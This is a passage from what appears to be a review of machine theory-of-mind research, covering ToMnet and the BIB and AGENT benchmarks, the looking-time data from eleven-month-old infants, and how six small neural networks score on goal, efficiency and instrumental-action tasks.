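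In the maze version, the four objects sometimes changed places just as the agent stepped on the subgoal. The agent could notice a swap only inside its window. Rabinowitz and colleagues built scenes in which the agent saw its preferred object, had to walk away from it to reach the subgoal, and would normally then turn back. If the object moved while within two cells of the agent, the agent was much less likely to turn back, but if the object was further away, the agent turned back as usual.

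ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it still predicted this pattern. Its predictions were less sharp in ordinary mazes, where distant swaps had some effect on the next step it predicted for the agent. When the researchers mixed agents with windows of different sizes, ToMnet inferred from past episodes roughly how far each agent could see.

The researchers were most surprised that the pattern stayed much the same when ToMnet was trained without any swaps, so it cannot have memorised how agents respond to them. It must have learned something from ordinary episodes that also applied to swaps, and the dispute is about what that was.

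In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) argue that networks may pass such tests through shortcuts, because training rewards good answers however the network reaches them, and every task can be solved without attributing mental states. They list ToMnet's test as one that a network might solve from the positions of things and the distances between them, but they do not claim that ToMnet did so.

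The objection is strong here because an agent's window is a square centred on the agent. An object is visible exactly when it is close, so the rule "agents react to nearby changes and otherwise carry on" makes the same predictions as "agents act on what they have seen". A network could learn the first rule without ever seeing a swap. To handle agents with different windows, it would only need to store the distance at which each agent reacts to things. This would make the shortcut a crude way of tracking what an agent can see, and researchers probably cannot distinguish the two from behaviour in these mazes.

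Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin rebuilt ToMnet with more varied maps, and their version also did well on a false-belief test (short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They attribute this to pattern recognition, helped by the roughly 10% of training data that showed false-belief scenarios. The point about training data does not apply to the original ToMnet when it was trained without swaps.

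Aru and colleagues think this research has value even if networks learn shortcuts. People also use automatic rules of thumb to understand others, and psychologists still debate whether chimpanzees and infants use simple cues to pass similar tests. They suggest finding the component of the network that seems to represent another agent's mental state, removing it, and checking whether the network still passes the test. They also recommend training networks in richer, open-ended worlds, where simple rules should work less often.

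These doubts apply less to goals than to beliefs. Aru and colleagues note that desires show clearly in behaviour, so a network could learn about them from visual input. Feelings or beliefs that someone hides would be much harder to learn about that way.

Another objection concerns the amount of training ToMnet needed. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old, and that an infant who learned this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations every day. The need for labels is less of a problem than it sounds, because each label is just what the agent did next. The number of demonstrations is evidence against ToMnet as an account of how infants learn, but not against the possibility of learning about goals from prediction.

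### An observer that sees only pixels

ToMnet's input was a stack of maps, with one for the walls, one for each object and one for the agent's position, plus a record of the agent's actions. The network therefore didn't have to find the agent. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) gave their network only the image from a camera above a small arena, where a robot drove towards green circles that served as food, sometimes with a red obstacle in the way.

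The robot followed one of four programmed behaviours. It drove straight to the food, took a path with one bend, took a zigzag path, or drove straight only if the obstacle did not hide the food. For the first three behaviours, the network received an image with the first half of the robot's path drawn as a dark smear. For the last, it received only the starting scene. It was trained with squared pixel error to produce the final image, with the whole path drawn in and any eaten food erased.

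On new scenes the network succeeded 98.5% of the time, but the test was fairly lenient. A prediction counted as correct if the path came within one robot's width of the right place, and in three of the behaviours the robot always reached the food. When the network was given only the starting scene for every behaviour, it could not determine which path the robot would take. It often drew a blurred blend of the possible paths, which squared error encourages.

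A further experiment separated distance from visibility, which ToMnet's mazes had not done. The robot now drove to the nearer of two circles, except when the obstacle hid that circle, in which case it drove to the farther one. Chen and colleagues call this a false-belief test, although the robot only fails to see one of the circles and is not mistaken about anything.

After training only on scenes where the nearer circle was visible, the network predicted correctly in 97.3% of such scenes but in only 56.82% of scenes where the obstacle hid that circle. In the training scenes, "the nearest circle" and "the nearest visible circle" were always the same, just as each object is always in the same place when objects never move. After training on equal numbers of both kinds of scene, the network scored 98.21% with the nearer circle visible and 100% with it hidden. It also changed its prediction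 correctly when the researchers moved the obstacle from one circle to the other.

So the network could learn from pixels that the obstacle matters, but it needed examples in which the obstacle changed what the robot did. Even then, it may have learned only that the robot's path never crosses a red block. Its predictions still worked when the researchers changed object sizes, but they got worse when the colours of food and obstacle were shifted 40% of the way towards each other, and failed at 60%. Chen and colleagues accept that no such test can prove whether an observer fully models the robot or only appears to.

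### Being given a slot for character, or discovering the need for one

The robot observer had no character net and did not need one, because there was only one robot and each image contained all the available evidence about what it would do. ToMnet did need to remember individual agents, but its designers solved much of that problem in advance by sorting past episodes by agent and building a slot to carry information from those episodes into the next. ToMnet learned to store an agent's preferred object in that slot. A generic predictor would also have to learn to recognize when the same agent has come back and to retain its earlier choices.

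Most later versions of ToMnet have added structure. *ToMCAT* (2025), which applies the idea to teams, keeps the character net and also gives it a profile of the observer, so that one model can predict many types of teammate from many points of view. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) divides the embedding, arguing that ToMnet's embeddings may mix desires with beliefs, which would make it impossible to change one without changing the other.

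Their network predicts where simulated pedestrians will go among 24 places of six types. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. One part of the network estimates the preferences from ten past walks. Another compares those walks with five recent ones to estimate which places the pedestrian believes are closed, since a pedestrian who has stopped visiting a favourite place may believe it is closed. The last part predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current path. If the researchers replace the estimated preferences, the predicted destinations shift to match. If they mark a place as closed in the estimated beliefs, it becomes a less likely destination.

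However, the simulator supplied the true preferences and beliefs as training labels, and Doering and colleagues do not claim that a network could recover them from behaviour alone. A network with the same inputs but no labels predicted destinations less well. A network with the labels but no divided slot did about as well as theirs. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the labels, and that learning to predict destinations did not by itself give the unlabelled network an equally useful summary of each pedestrian.

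A slot is not always necessary. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by interacting automata. The networks developed a separate internal record for each automaton. These automata have hidden states but no goals, so the result shows that a predictor can learn to represent agents separately, but does not show that it will learn their goals. The scene with the swapped objects has only one agent, but a generic predictor still has to retain the agent's choices from the familiarisation trials for the test.

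## Infant experiments turned into tests for machines

The scene with the swapped objects is the first task in BIB, the test suite by Gandhi and colleagues. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials and one test trial. The viewer looks straight down on a 10-by-10 grid, where one coloured shape, the agent, moves around black barriers towards other shapes, the objects. None of the shapes has eyes or limbs, so the viewer can recognise the agent only by its movement. The designers assume that the agent can see the whole grid, even behind the barriers.

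### The tasks

The infant version has six tasks, each with two possible endings.

| Task | Familiarisation | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Agent goes to the same object, in about the same place each time | Objects have swapped; agent goes to the same object | Objects have swapped; agent goes to the other object |
| Multi-agent | Agent goes to the same object, in widely varying places | A new agent goes to the other object | The original agent goes to the other object |
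| Inaccessible goal | Agent goes to the same object, in widely varying places | Barriers enclose that object; agent goes to the other one | Both objects are within reach; agent goes to the other one |
| Efficient agent | Agent takes the shortest route around barriers | Barriers have gone or changed; agent takes the shortest route | Barriers have gone or changed; agent makes a needless detour |
| Inefficient agent | Agent makes the same detours with nothing in its way | Agent takes the shortest route | Agent makes a needless detour |
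| Instrumental action | Agent uses a key to remove a green barrier around an object, then goes to the object | Barrier has gone or blocks nothing; agent goes straight to the object | Barrier has gone or blocks nothing; agent goes to the key |

The goal-directed task is the only one whose familiarisation trials leave open whether the agent wants an object or a place. In the multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tasks, the objects move around from the start, so an observer could work out from those trials alone that the agent wants an object.

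In those two tasks, the observer should have little or no expectation about the outcome labeled "expected". Suppose an observer is 90% sure that the original agent will go to its usual object, and thinks a new agent is equally likely to go to either one. If the agent goes to the other object, the observer's surprise is 3.3 bits for the original agent and 1 bit for the new one. An observer who assumed that all agents share one preference would be equally surprised by both.

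Machines also take some versions that infants did not. For the inefficient agent, Gandhi and colleagues show a machine the same needless detour twice, once by an agent that was efficient during familiarisation and once by an agent that was not. Only the first should be surprising. In an extra version of the instrumental task, the agent goes to the key in both outcomes, and this makes sense only when the green barrier encloses the object. That version catches a model that has merely learned that agents go straight to objects, a rule that works well in the other two. (A 2024 extension of BIB added eight more tasks.)

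### Training on parts and testing on combinations

Infants have eleven months of experience before the test, while BIB gives machines a background training set of 28,000 episodes in the same kind of grid. In 10,000 of them, an agent travels to a single object, going around any barriers in the way. In another 10,000, two objects are right next to the agent, and it approaches the same one every time, wherever that object is. A further 4,000 have one nearby object and a new agent that replaces the first during the episode. In the last 4,000, the green barrier encloses the agent itself, which uses the key to get out and then goes to the object.

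In training, therefore, agents travel and choose, but no agent travels to an object it has chosen over another. No agent replaces another in a scene with two objects, and the green barrier never encloses an object.

Gandhi and colleagues left out these combinations on purpose. To pass BIB, a model has to combine things it learned separately, whereas ToMnet was tested on mazes much like those in its training. A model also cannot learn directly to sort the videos into expected and unexpected, because the training set contains no unexpected outcomes.

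This makes success more impressive but failure harder to interpret. A model might represent an agent's preference and still fail because its training never required applying a preference to a longer journey. But the training set is fair on the central point, whether agents pursue objects or places. In the episodes with two objects, the preferred object changes position from trial to trial, which gives a predictor the evidence it needs to learn that agents pursue objects.

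The training set is less fair as preparation for tests with inefficient agents, because it contains none. Even an ideal predictor of these videos would have no basis for treating an agent that had just made eight pointless detours differently from any other. Gandhi and colleagues do allow models to use knowledge from other training or built into their design.

### Scoring a machine

Each task has 1,000 pairs of videos, with one video in each pair showing the expected outcome and the other the unexpected one. The surprise score is again the largest error on any single step of the test trial. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the unexpected outcome has the higher score, and random guessing will usually give an accuracy between 47% and 53%.

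Gandhi and colleagues also tried averaging the error over the trial, but this consistently gave their models lower scores. They chose the measure that favoured the models, so a failure on it is stronger evidence against them. However, one badly predicted frame can decide a pair under this measure, even if the frame has nothing to do with the agent's choice.

The designers also balanced distances, so that the preferred object was not consistently nearer or farther than the other. A model that always predicts that the agent will go to the nearer object therefore has no advantage in the goal-directed task. A model that predicts that the agent will return to the same place should score close to zero.

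Infant experiments measure a difference in a group's average looking times, not a percentage that can be compared with a machine's score. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that no measure would put infants at 100%, so it is unclear what score a machine needs to be as successful as an infant.

### What eleven-month-olds expected

Stojnić and colleagues tested infants at home over Zoom. They asked caretakers to close their eyes and not communicate with the infants during the videos. An experimenter who did not know which trial was playing timed how long the infant looked. Each video froze when the agent reached an object, and the last frame stayed on the screen for up to a minute while the infant kept looking.

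Experiment 1 covered only the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks, where earlier research had given the most consistent results. It included 26 infants, with 24 in each task. Gandhi and colleagues reported the average looking times in an early workshop paper. Infants looked for 8.5 seconds when the agent went to the other object and 5.3 seconds when it went to its usual one (p = .040). They looked for 12.5 seconds when the agent took a needless detour and 8.0 seconds when it took the efficient route (p = .016). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants had no expectation.

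The journal article appears to misprint its efficiency result as F(1, 23) = 2.60, p = .016. That F value corresponds to a p of about .12. A *t* value of 2.60 with 23 degrees of freedom does give .016, and the workshop paper reports the same p value, so 2.60 is probably a *t* value printed as an F.

A more serious problem with Experiment 1 was that the detour took longer than the efficient route, which gave infants more to watch. When the researchers counted only looking after the video had ended, infants still looked longer at the unexpected outcomes, but neither difference was significant (p = .090 for the goal and .159 for efficiency). However, this stricter count misses any surprise while the agent is still moving.

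In Experiment 2, Stojnić and colleagues made the two test videos in the efficiency task equally long and registered their analysis plan in advance. They tested 58 infants in 288 sessions, and 32 of the infants completed all six tasks.

| Task | Infants | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 48 | .049 | Longer looking at the unexpected outcome |
| Multi-agent | 49 | .071 | No significant difference; longer looking at the *expected* outcome |
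| Inaccessible goal | 47 | .891 | No significant difference |
| Efficient agent | 47 | .008 | Longer looking at the unexpected outcome |
| Inefficient agent | 49 | .119 | No significant difference |
| Instrumental action | 48 | .853 | No significant difference |

The goal result barely reaches the usual significance threshold of .05. Failed replications have also raised doubts about how well infants attribute goals, as Kiley Hamlin notes in a co-written conference abstract. However, this was the second experiment to find the difference, and combining the p values from both experiments with Fisher's method gives about .014. The goal expectation is probably real in these displays, though the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the efficiency expectation.

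Both results also extend what researchers knew about infants. Most earlier experiments used live actors, puppets or animations seen from the side, while these infants looked down on a maze of plain shapes. The infants seem to have understood that a barrier can block an agent's path without hiding the object from it. Otherwise they would have had little reason to expect the agent to head efficiently for an object on the other side.

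### Why infants showed no difference on four tasks

In the multi-agent task, infants tended to look longer at the outcome that should have been less surprising. Stojnić and colleagues suspect that the new agent caught the infants' attention because it appeared only in that outcome. An earlier study, which did find the expectation, showed the new agent in both outcomes. Visual novelty is again a problem, and this task's design does not control for it.

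The inaccessible-goal task has a different complication. The barriers change position between familiarisation and test, so infants may have taken the new layout for a new place, and earlier work suggests that they do not always expect an agent to keep its goal when the agent moves somewhere else. Infants may also have been surprised simply that an object had become unreachable, which would have made them look longer at the expected outcome.

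The researchers suggest that the key explains the infants' results on the instrumental task. Infants of about this age understand that someone may pull a cloth to bring a toy within reach, but cloths are familiar to them. The key was an unfamiliar shape that made a green barrier vanish, and these infants had no chance to try it out. In an earlier preprint, Stojnić and colleagues also divided the infants by how much their looking had dropped during familiarisation. The 21 infants whose looking had dropped by half looked for an average of 7.14 seconds when the agent went to the unnecessary key and 5.25 seconds when it went straight to the object. The other 27 showed the opposite pattern, averaging 8.83 and 10.00 seconds. Eight trials may have been too few for many infants to take in such a complicated scene. But the researchers had not planned this analysis and found the pattern in only one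 of the six tasks, so it is at best a reason to repeat the experiment with more familiarisation.

The inefficient-agent task has no single right answer, because earlier experiments support two different predictions. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues found that infants who had watched pointless jumps had no expectation about how the agent would move afterwards. In a 2017 study, Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke found that infants expect such an agent to become efficient if a new obstacle appears. BIB's version removes the obstacles in some test scenes and adds them in others, so it may have prompted different expectations in different infants.

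The order of the tasks may also have mattered. In another unplanned comparison from the preprint, infants who started with the efficient agent looked about equally long at the inefficient agent's two routes, 7.74 seconds for the detour and 7.32 for the direct path. Those who started with the inefficient agent looked longer at its detour, 11.05 seconds compared with 8.32 for the direct path.

In the published article, Stojnić and colleagues still conclude that infants expect efficiency even from agents that have been inefficient. They rely mainly on the finding that infants' responses to the two kinds of agent did not differ significantly (p = .484). This is weak evidence, because infants' responses to the inefficient agent also did not differ significantly from what they would be if infants had no expectation. The data are compatible with both earlier findings.

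Kunin and colleagues found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations across their 76 studies, and a group of about 48 infants is small for detecting an effect of that size. If the true effect is 0.29 and an infant's two looking times are moderately correlated, an experiment with 48 infants would detect it only about half the time. Failing to find a difference on these four tasks is therefore not good evidence that infants lack the expectations.

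### AGENT and its adult judges

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) also adapted infant experiments into a test suite, *AGENT*, but used adults to check the answers. Its 8,400 videos are three-dimensional animations in which a sphere, cone or cube climbs ramps, jumps over walls and crosses gaps. The researchers combined them into 1,920 trials for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. As in BIB, the training trials show only expected behaviour.

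The trials fall into four scenarios:

- Goal preferences: the agent goes to one of two objects in a single familiarisation video. At test it goes to the same object or the other one, and in half the test videos the objects have changed places.
- Action efficiency: the agent gets past an obstacle to reach an object. At test the obstacle has gone, moved, shrunk or gained a door or bridge, and the agent takes either an efficient route or its old one. In one variant, the surprising video shows it passing straight through a wall.
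- Unobserved constraints: the agent takes a curved path, partly hidden behind a screen. The screen then falls and reveals either an obstacle that explains the curve or nothing that does.
- Cost and reward: the agent crosses a medium obstacle for one object but only an easy one for the other. At test it sees both together for the first time, and should choose the object for which it had made the greater effort.

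The last two scenarios have no counterpart in BIB. In the third, the observer knows the goal and has to infer the obstacle, which reverses the reasoning in the efficiency scenario. In the fourth, the observer never sees the agent choose between the objects during familiarisation, so the agent's effort is the only evidence of its preference. A model that had learned only to expect the same choice again would have no earlier choice on which to base a prediction.

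To check that the intended answers match human judgment, Shu and colleagues recruited 300 adults online to watch the familiarisation videos and rate how surprising the test video was, from 0 to 100. The researchers collected 10 ratings for each of 240 test trials, and no participant saw both versions of the same scene. The average rating was always higher for the surprising version than for the expected one. Shu and colleagues estimate that a single adult would order 91% of pairs correctly overall, 95% for goal preferences and 87% for cost and reward.

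The ratings show that the answers make sense to adults, but infants might not respond the same way to these videos, because adults may reach their ratings by explicit reasoning that infants cannot do. For the two basic expectations, infant experiments with other displays provide indirect support.

AGENT is better than BIB for testing how well a model generalizes. BIB has one fixed split between training and test, while Shu and colleagues propose four kinds. A model can train on all but one type of trial within a scenario, or on three whole scenarios, and then be tested on what was left out. In the harder versions, it trains on a single type or a single scenario and is tested on all the rest. If accuracy drops sharply on an unfamiliar type, the model has probably learned a pattern specific to the types it saw.

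BIB is better than AGENT at exposing a model that predicts agents will return to the same place. Such a model should get almost every pair wrong in BIB's goal-directed task. In AGENT's goal scenario, it would be right whenever the objects had stayed in place and wrong whenever they had swapped, so its overall score would be close to chance.

Another shortcut works on some of AGENT's goal trials. In two of the four types, the less preferred object is harder to reach at test, so a model can choose correctly just by expecting the agent to avoid effort. If it guessed on the other two types, and all four were equally common, it would score 75% without tracking any preference. The types in which both objects are equally hard to reach therefore measure the goal expectation better than the scenario's average does.

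AGENT also supplies the exact position, size and category of everything in a scene, and Shu and colleagues use this information for their main results. A model given this information does not have to discover which shape is the agent. BIB provides similar descriptions of its scenes, but one of the models Gandhi and colleagues tested received only the pixels.

### Infant-like and correct are different standards

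Under BIB's scoring, a good observer should pass all six tasks, but the eleven-month-olds showed the intended difference on only two. A machine's score therefore doesn't measure how infant-like it is. For example, a network that showed more surprise at a new agent than at the original one would score below chance on the multi-agent task, even though the infants' responses tended in the same direction.

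The reverse can happen with a model that has goals and planning built in, such as the one in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022). If such a model succeeded on the instrumental task, it would outperform the infants without being a better model of them.

Stojnić and colleagues tried to measure directly how infant-like each network was. They converted the infants' looking times and the networks' surprise scores to a common scale, in standard deviations from the average for each task, and calculated how far each network was from the infants across the six tasks. They also included an imaginary observer with no expectations, whose score was always zero. This observer was 0.143 from the infants, closer than any of the networks.

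Infants' average looking times differed little between outcomes, so an observer with no preference either way is never far from the infants' scores. The measure also penalises confidence. A machine that separated the outcomes cleanly in every task would score about 1 for each unexpected outcome, at least 0.85 away from the infants' scores, even though it had made no mistakes. Much of the variation in looking times comes from tiredness, distraction and differences between infants, which a machine need not reproduce. It makes more sense to compare the direction of surprise, and only on tasks where infants reliably show one.

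The infants agree with the answer key only on the goal-directed and efficient-agent tasks. If a generic predictor passes both, it has reached the same expectations as infants, who are a very different kind of learner. On the other tasks, BIB's infant data cannot establish agreement, and other infant experiments may be a better comparison. For example, a 2007 study by Buresh and Woodward used live actors and found that nine-month-olds do tie a preference to a particular person. A network that passed the multi-agent task would match those infants, but not the ones who took the task over Zoom.

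## How predictors trained on simple animations do on these tests

Between 2021 and 2024, researchers tested six small neural networks on BIB. All six expect agents to take the shortest route to an object, but only two, both transformers, usually expect the agent to pursue the same object after the swap.

### The six networks

Gandhi and colleagues modelled BC-MLP, BC-RNN and Video-RNN on ToMnet, so each network turns the familiarisation trials into a character embedding and combines this with the current frame of the test trial. BC-MLP and BC-RNN use behaviour cloning, which means they predict the agent's next movement. BC-MLP picks moments at random from the familiarisation trials and averages them, so it ignores their order. BC-RNN is a recurrent network, which reads each trial frame by frame and updates a memory after each one. Video-RNN reads the trials in the same way but predicts every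 pixel of the next frame.

A transformer instead compares each part of its input with the other parts and draws mostly on the relevant ones, an operation called attention. *Winning Solution of the BIB MVCS Challenge 2022* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) describes a video transformer that predicts both the next frame and the agent's next position. To save memory, it uses only the three patches of each past frame that changed most, which will usually include the agent. Its surprise score counts only the error in the agent's predicted position.

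Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, trained a transformer that predicts only the next frame. It receives one randomly chosen familiarisation trial instead of all eight. Its training included BIB's background videos and twelve other kinds of video in the same style. None of them shows an agent travelling to one of two possible goals, so that combination was still new at test.

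The last network, IRENE (Intuitive Reasoning Network), predicts the agent's next position from a description of the shapes in each frame rather than from images. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, gave it a list of each shape's type, position, colour and form, and a set of links that record how the shapes are arranged.

The networks differ in how much information they receive about which shape is the agent. IRENE's input labels one shape "agent". The two behaviour-cloning networks receive the agent's movements along with the frames, and the video transformer learns from the agent's true position, so their training data identify the agent indirectly. Only Video-RNN and the transformer by Li and colleagues learn from pixels alone, with nothing marking the agent. Of these two, the transformer is closer to a generic predictor,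 because Video-RNN also has ToMnet's built-in component for representing an agent's character.

In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold (2023) report that their video transformer has 772,162 weights and the behaviour-cloning networks have 925,666 and 986,306. Networks this small can show that a task is learnable by succeeding at it, but their failures are weak evidence about what a much larger predictor would learn from the same videos.

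### The scores

The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. The first three columns come from Gandhi and colleagues, the fourth from the 2022 paper by Hein and Diepold, the fifth from Li and colleagues, and the last from Bortoletto and colleagues.

| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | Frame transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Told which shape is the agent?* | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | Indirectly | No | Yes |
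| Goal-directed | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 73.7 | 48.5 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 85.8 |
| Efficient agent, detour along the old path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 98.1 |
| Efficient agent, detour of equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
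| Instrumental, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Instrumental, irrelevant barrier | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 57.3 | 52.4 |
| Instrumental, blocking barrier | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 21.4 | 83.5 |

Other papers sometimes give different figures for the same network. This is mostly because Hein and Diepold scored their video transformer in two ways. The table uses the error on the worst frame, as Gandhi and colleagues did. The average error over the whole trial gives higher scores on most tasks, including 82.1% on the goal-directed task, and those are the scores that Li and colleagues quote. (Their table also gives the video transformer 78.9% on the inaccessible-goal task, the same as their own network, but their text gives 89.8%, which matches Hein and Diepold. The 78.9 is probably a copying error.)

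### Which object the agent will approach

BC-MLP scored 26.3% on the goal-directed task, which means that it mostly expected the agent to return to the same place. This is surprising because BC-MLP predicted the background videos well, and agents in those videos pursue their preferred object wherever it is. But they do so only at close range, so a network has to extrapolate to objects that are further away. BC-MLP and the video transformer learned from the same videos but made opposite predictions, so the difference must come from how the two networks are built and trained.

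Gandhi and colleagues found that the two recurrent networks, which scored about 48%, expected the agent to go to the closer object in about 70% of trials. The designers had balanced the distances, so this nearest-object rule is right about as often as it is wrong, and a score near 50% doesn't show that the networks had no expectation. The background training does little to discourage the rule, because no agent there passes a nearby object to reach a distant one.

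Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the recurrent networks did poorly because the familiarisation trials were longer at test. But BC-RNN may never have learned to track preferences well, even with nearby objects. When Stojnić and colleagues trained new copies of the networks, BC-RNN's error on the training videos with two nearby objects was about ten times BC-MLP's.

More information about the goal did not help either. Gandhi and colleagues also trained a network by reinforcement learning from recorded behaviour, with a reward based on how close the agent was to its goal. The familiarisation data also included this reward, but the network scored only 45.7% on the goal-directed task.

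The transformers did much better, at 80.8% and 73.7%. The second score, from the frame transformer, matters most for whether prediction alone is enough. This model had no labels, agent positions or slot for character, and it saw only one familiarisation trial, but its surprise score was still higher for the wrong object in nearly three-quarters of the pairs. Guessing would almost never score that high on 1,000 pairs. Li and colleagues credit attention, which lets a network relate the elements of a scene to each other.

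What the transformers learned is less clear. Hein and Diepold removed patches of a familiarisation trial one at a time to see which affected the video transformer's prediction. In 52.6% of cases, the most influential patch came from the last two frames, when the agent arrives at the object. The network may therefore use a rule such as "the agent will go to whatever it touched last".

The video transformer also did about as well with one familiarisation trial as with eight. This is only weak evidence that it relies on the last object touched, because agents in the background training never change their preference, so even an ideal predictor of those videos would need to see only one choice. A better test, which BIB does not include, would show only one object during familiarisation and add a second at test. Unlike infants, a network that relied on the last object touched would still predict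 that the agent would go to the first object.

A network can evidently do well on the inaccessible-goal task without tracking preferences, so a high score is not clear evidence of a goal expectation. All six networks scored between 74% and 86%, including the four that were at or below chance on the goal-directed task. Suppose a network has learned only that agents go to objects they can reach. When barriers enclose one object, it gives a probability of 1 to the agent going to the other, and its surprise is 0 bits. When both objects are within reach, it gives each a probability of one half, and its surprise is 1 bit. BIB labels the second outcome unexpected, so the network passes. Stojnić and colleagues suggest this explanation for Video-RNN. But Video-RNN may not have learned even that, because Gandhi and colleagues found that it often predicted that the agent would go to the enclosed object.

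### Short routes and wasteful agents

Every network was close to perfect on the efficient-agent task. In one version, the agent makes its detour along the old path. In the other, the detour takes as long as the efficient route, so a network cannot pass just by making larger prediction errors on longer videos. New shapes made little difference to Video-RNN, which still scored 98.5% and 96.9%. But the same design scored only 66.3% and 75.4% when Gandhi and colleagues trained and tested it on three-dimensional versions of the videos. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of predicting movement in depth from pixels.

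These scores are less impressive than they look, because the test requires much the same prediction as the 10,000 training episodes in which an agent travels to a single object. A network can pass it without using the familiarisation trials. Infants did use them in the experiment by Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, expecting the direct path only from a circle whose earlier jumps had made sense.

In the inefficient-agent task, a needless detour should produce a larger prediction error when the agent used to be efficient than when it was always inefficient. The recurrent networks' errors hardly differed between the two agents. The video transformer scored 34.1%, meaning its error was usually larger for the agent that had always been inefficient.

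Hein and Diepold found that the video transformer's lower layers, which process the familiarisation trials, responded differently to the two agents, but the difference almost disappeared in the higher layers. Average surprise was only slightly higher for the inefficient agent, probably because the training data contained no inefficient agents. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two errors is larger, so a tiny but consistent difference can produce a score far from 50%.

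That caution also applies to the good scores of the frame transformer (80.4%) and IRENE (85.7%). Neither network's BIB training included an inefficient agent, so they had little opportunity to learn that some agents waste effort. During familiarisation, the inefficient agent makes its detours in open space, while the efficient agent makes the same movements around a barrier. The networks could therefore have passed without any notion of efficiency, by predicting that an agent will repeat what it did in a similar-looking scene. That would make their prediction error smaller for the inefficient agent's detour.

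The two papers on the early networks also reach different conclusions about inefficient agents. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the recurrent networks expect every agent to be efficient, whatever it did before. Stojnić and colleagues, who tested new copies of the networks on the infants' videos, concluded that the networks expect efficiency only from agents that have been efficient. This may be because Gandhi and colleagues compared the same detour by an efficient agent and an inefficient one, while Stojnić and colleagues compared a detour and a direct route by one inefficient agent. A network that was never trained on inefficient agents may predict their movements badly on either route. Its prediction error could then be as large for an inefficient agent's detour as for an efficient agent's, and just as large for the inefficient agent's direct route.

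### Passing the key task without understanding the key

On the instrumental-action task, a network that only learned the rule "agents go straight to objects" can seem to understand tools, because the rule gives the right answer whenever the green barrier is absent or blocks nothing. With no barrier, five of the six networks scored about 98% or more.

The rule does not help in the blocking-barrier version, where the agent goes to the key in both test videos. The three early networks scored between 47% and 63% on this version. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the background training is partly responsible. In that training, the barrier encloses the agent and the key is close by, so trips to the key make up only a small part of what a network has to predict.

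The video transformer scored 91.9% with an irrelevant barrier and 64.2% with a blocking one (82.1% with the error averaged over the trial). But its predicted frames suggest that it had not learned how the key works. Hein and Diepold found that it usually predicted that the key would vanish on the agent's first step. In 47% of cases, the possible first steps it predicted for the agent also included the key's location, even when the key was far away. Its frames often showed the green barrier gone by the end of the episode, although the agent had never used the key. These errors fit the training videos, where the key is next to the agent and the barrier is always gone by the time the agent reaches its goal.

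The frame transformer made a similar mistake and scored only 21.4% with a blocking barrier. It predicted that the barrier would fade before the agent had reached the lock. Li and colleagues think it had learned to associate the fading with the number of frames that had passed. At test the agent travels further to reach the key, so the barrier stays longer than the network predicts. Using pixel error as the surprise score probably made this worse, because a large barrier that is still there when the network predicts it will be gone can outweigh any error about the agent. The video transformer's score avoids this problem because it counts only the agent's position.

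IRENE did best with a blocking barrier, at 83.5%. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that it relies less on shortcuts than the other networks. But it scored only 52.4% when the barrier blocked nothing, and a network that understood the barrier should pass that version too. IRENE may have learned a cruder rule, such as that an agent might go to the key whenever there is a green barrier.

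Bortoletto and colleagues also trained IRENE on every combination of BIB's four kinds of training video. With all four, it averaged 71.5% on the instrumental task. Without the videos that show the key in use, it averaged 80.4%. The highest average, about 87%, came from training only on videos of agents travelling to a single object. The average score on this task is therefore a poor measure of whether a network understands tools.

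### Can IRENE know whose preference it is?

On the multi-agent task, which tests whether a network ties a preference to a particular agent, every network except IRENE scored about 50%. This suggests that the two transformers succeeded on the goal-directed task by predicting that the object approached before would be approached again, no matter which agent was on the screen. The video transformer also did not keep track of the agent reliably. Hein and Diepold report that in 27.9% of the videos with a new agent, it drew the old one in its predicted frame.

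The background training provides little signal for doing better, because it never shows one agent replacing another in a scene with two objects. A network can learn that preferences differ from episode to episode, but "this agent prefers the heart" and "the heart is the goal in this episode" predict the same training videos. As with objects and places, only a network's architecture can make it favour one interpretation over the other.

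IRENE nevertheless scored 74.9% (79.4% elsewhere in the same paper), and Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can tie preferences to particular agents. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with IRENE's score of 48.5% on the goal-directed task. If IRENE has not learned which object the original agent prefers, the agent's change of object cannot explain its higher prediction error.

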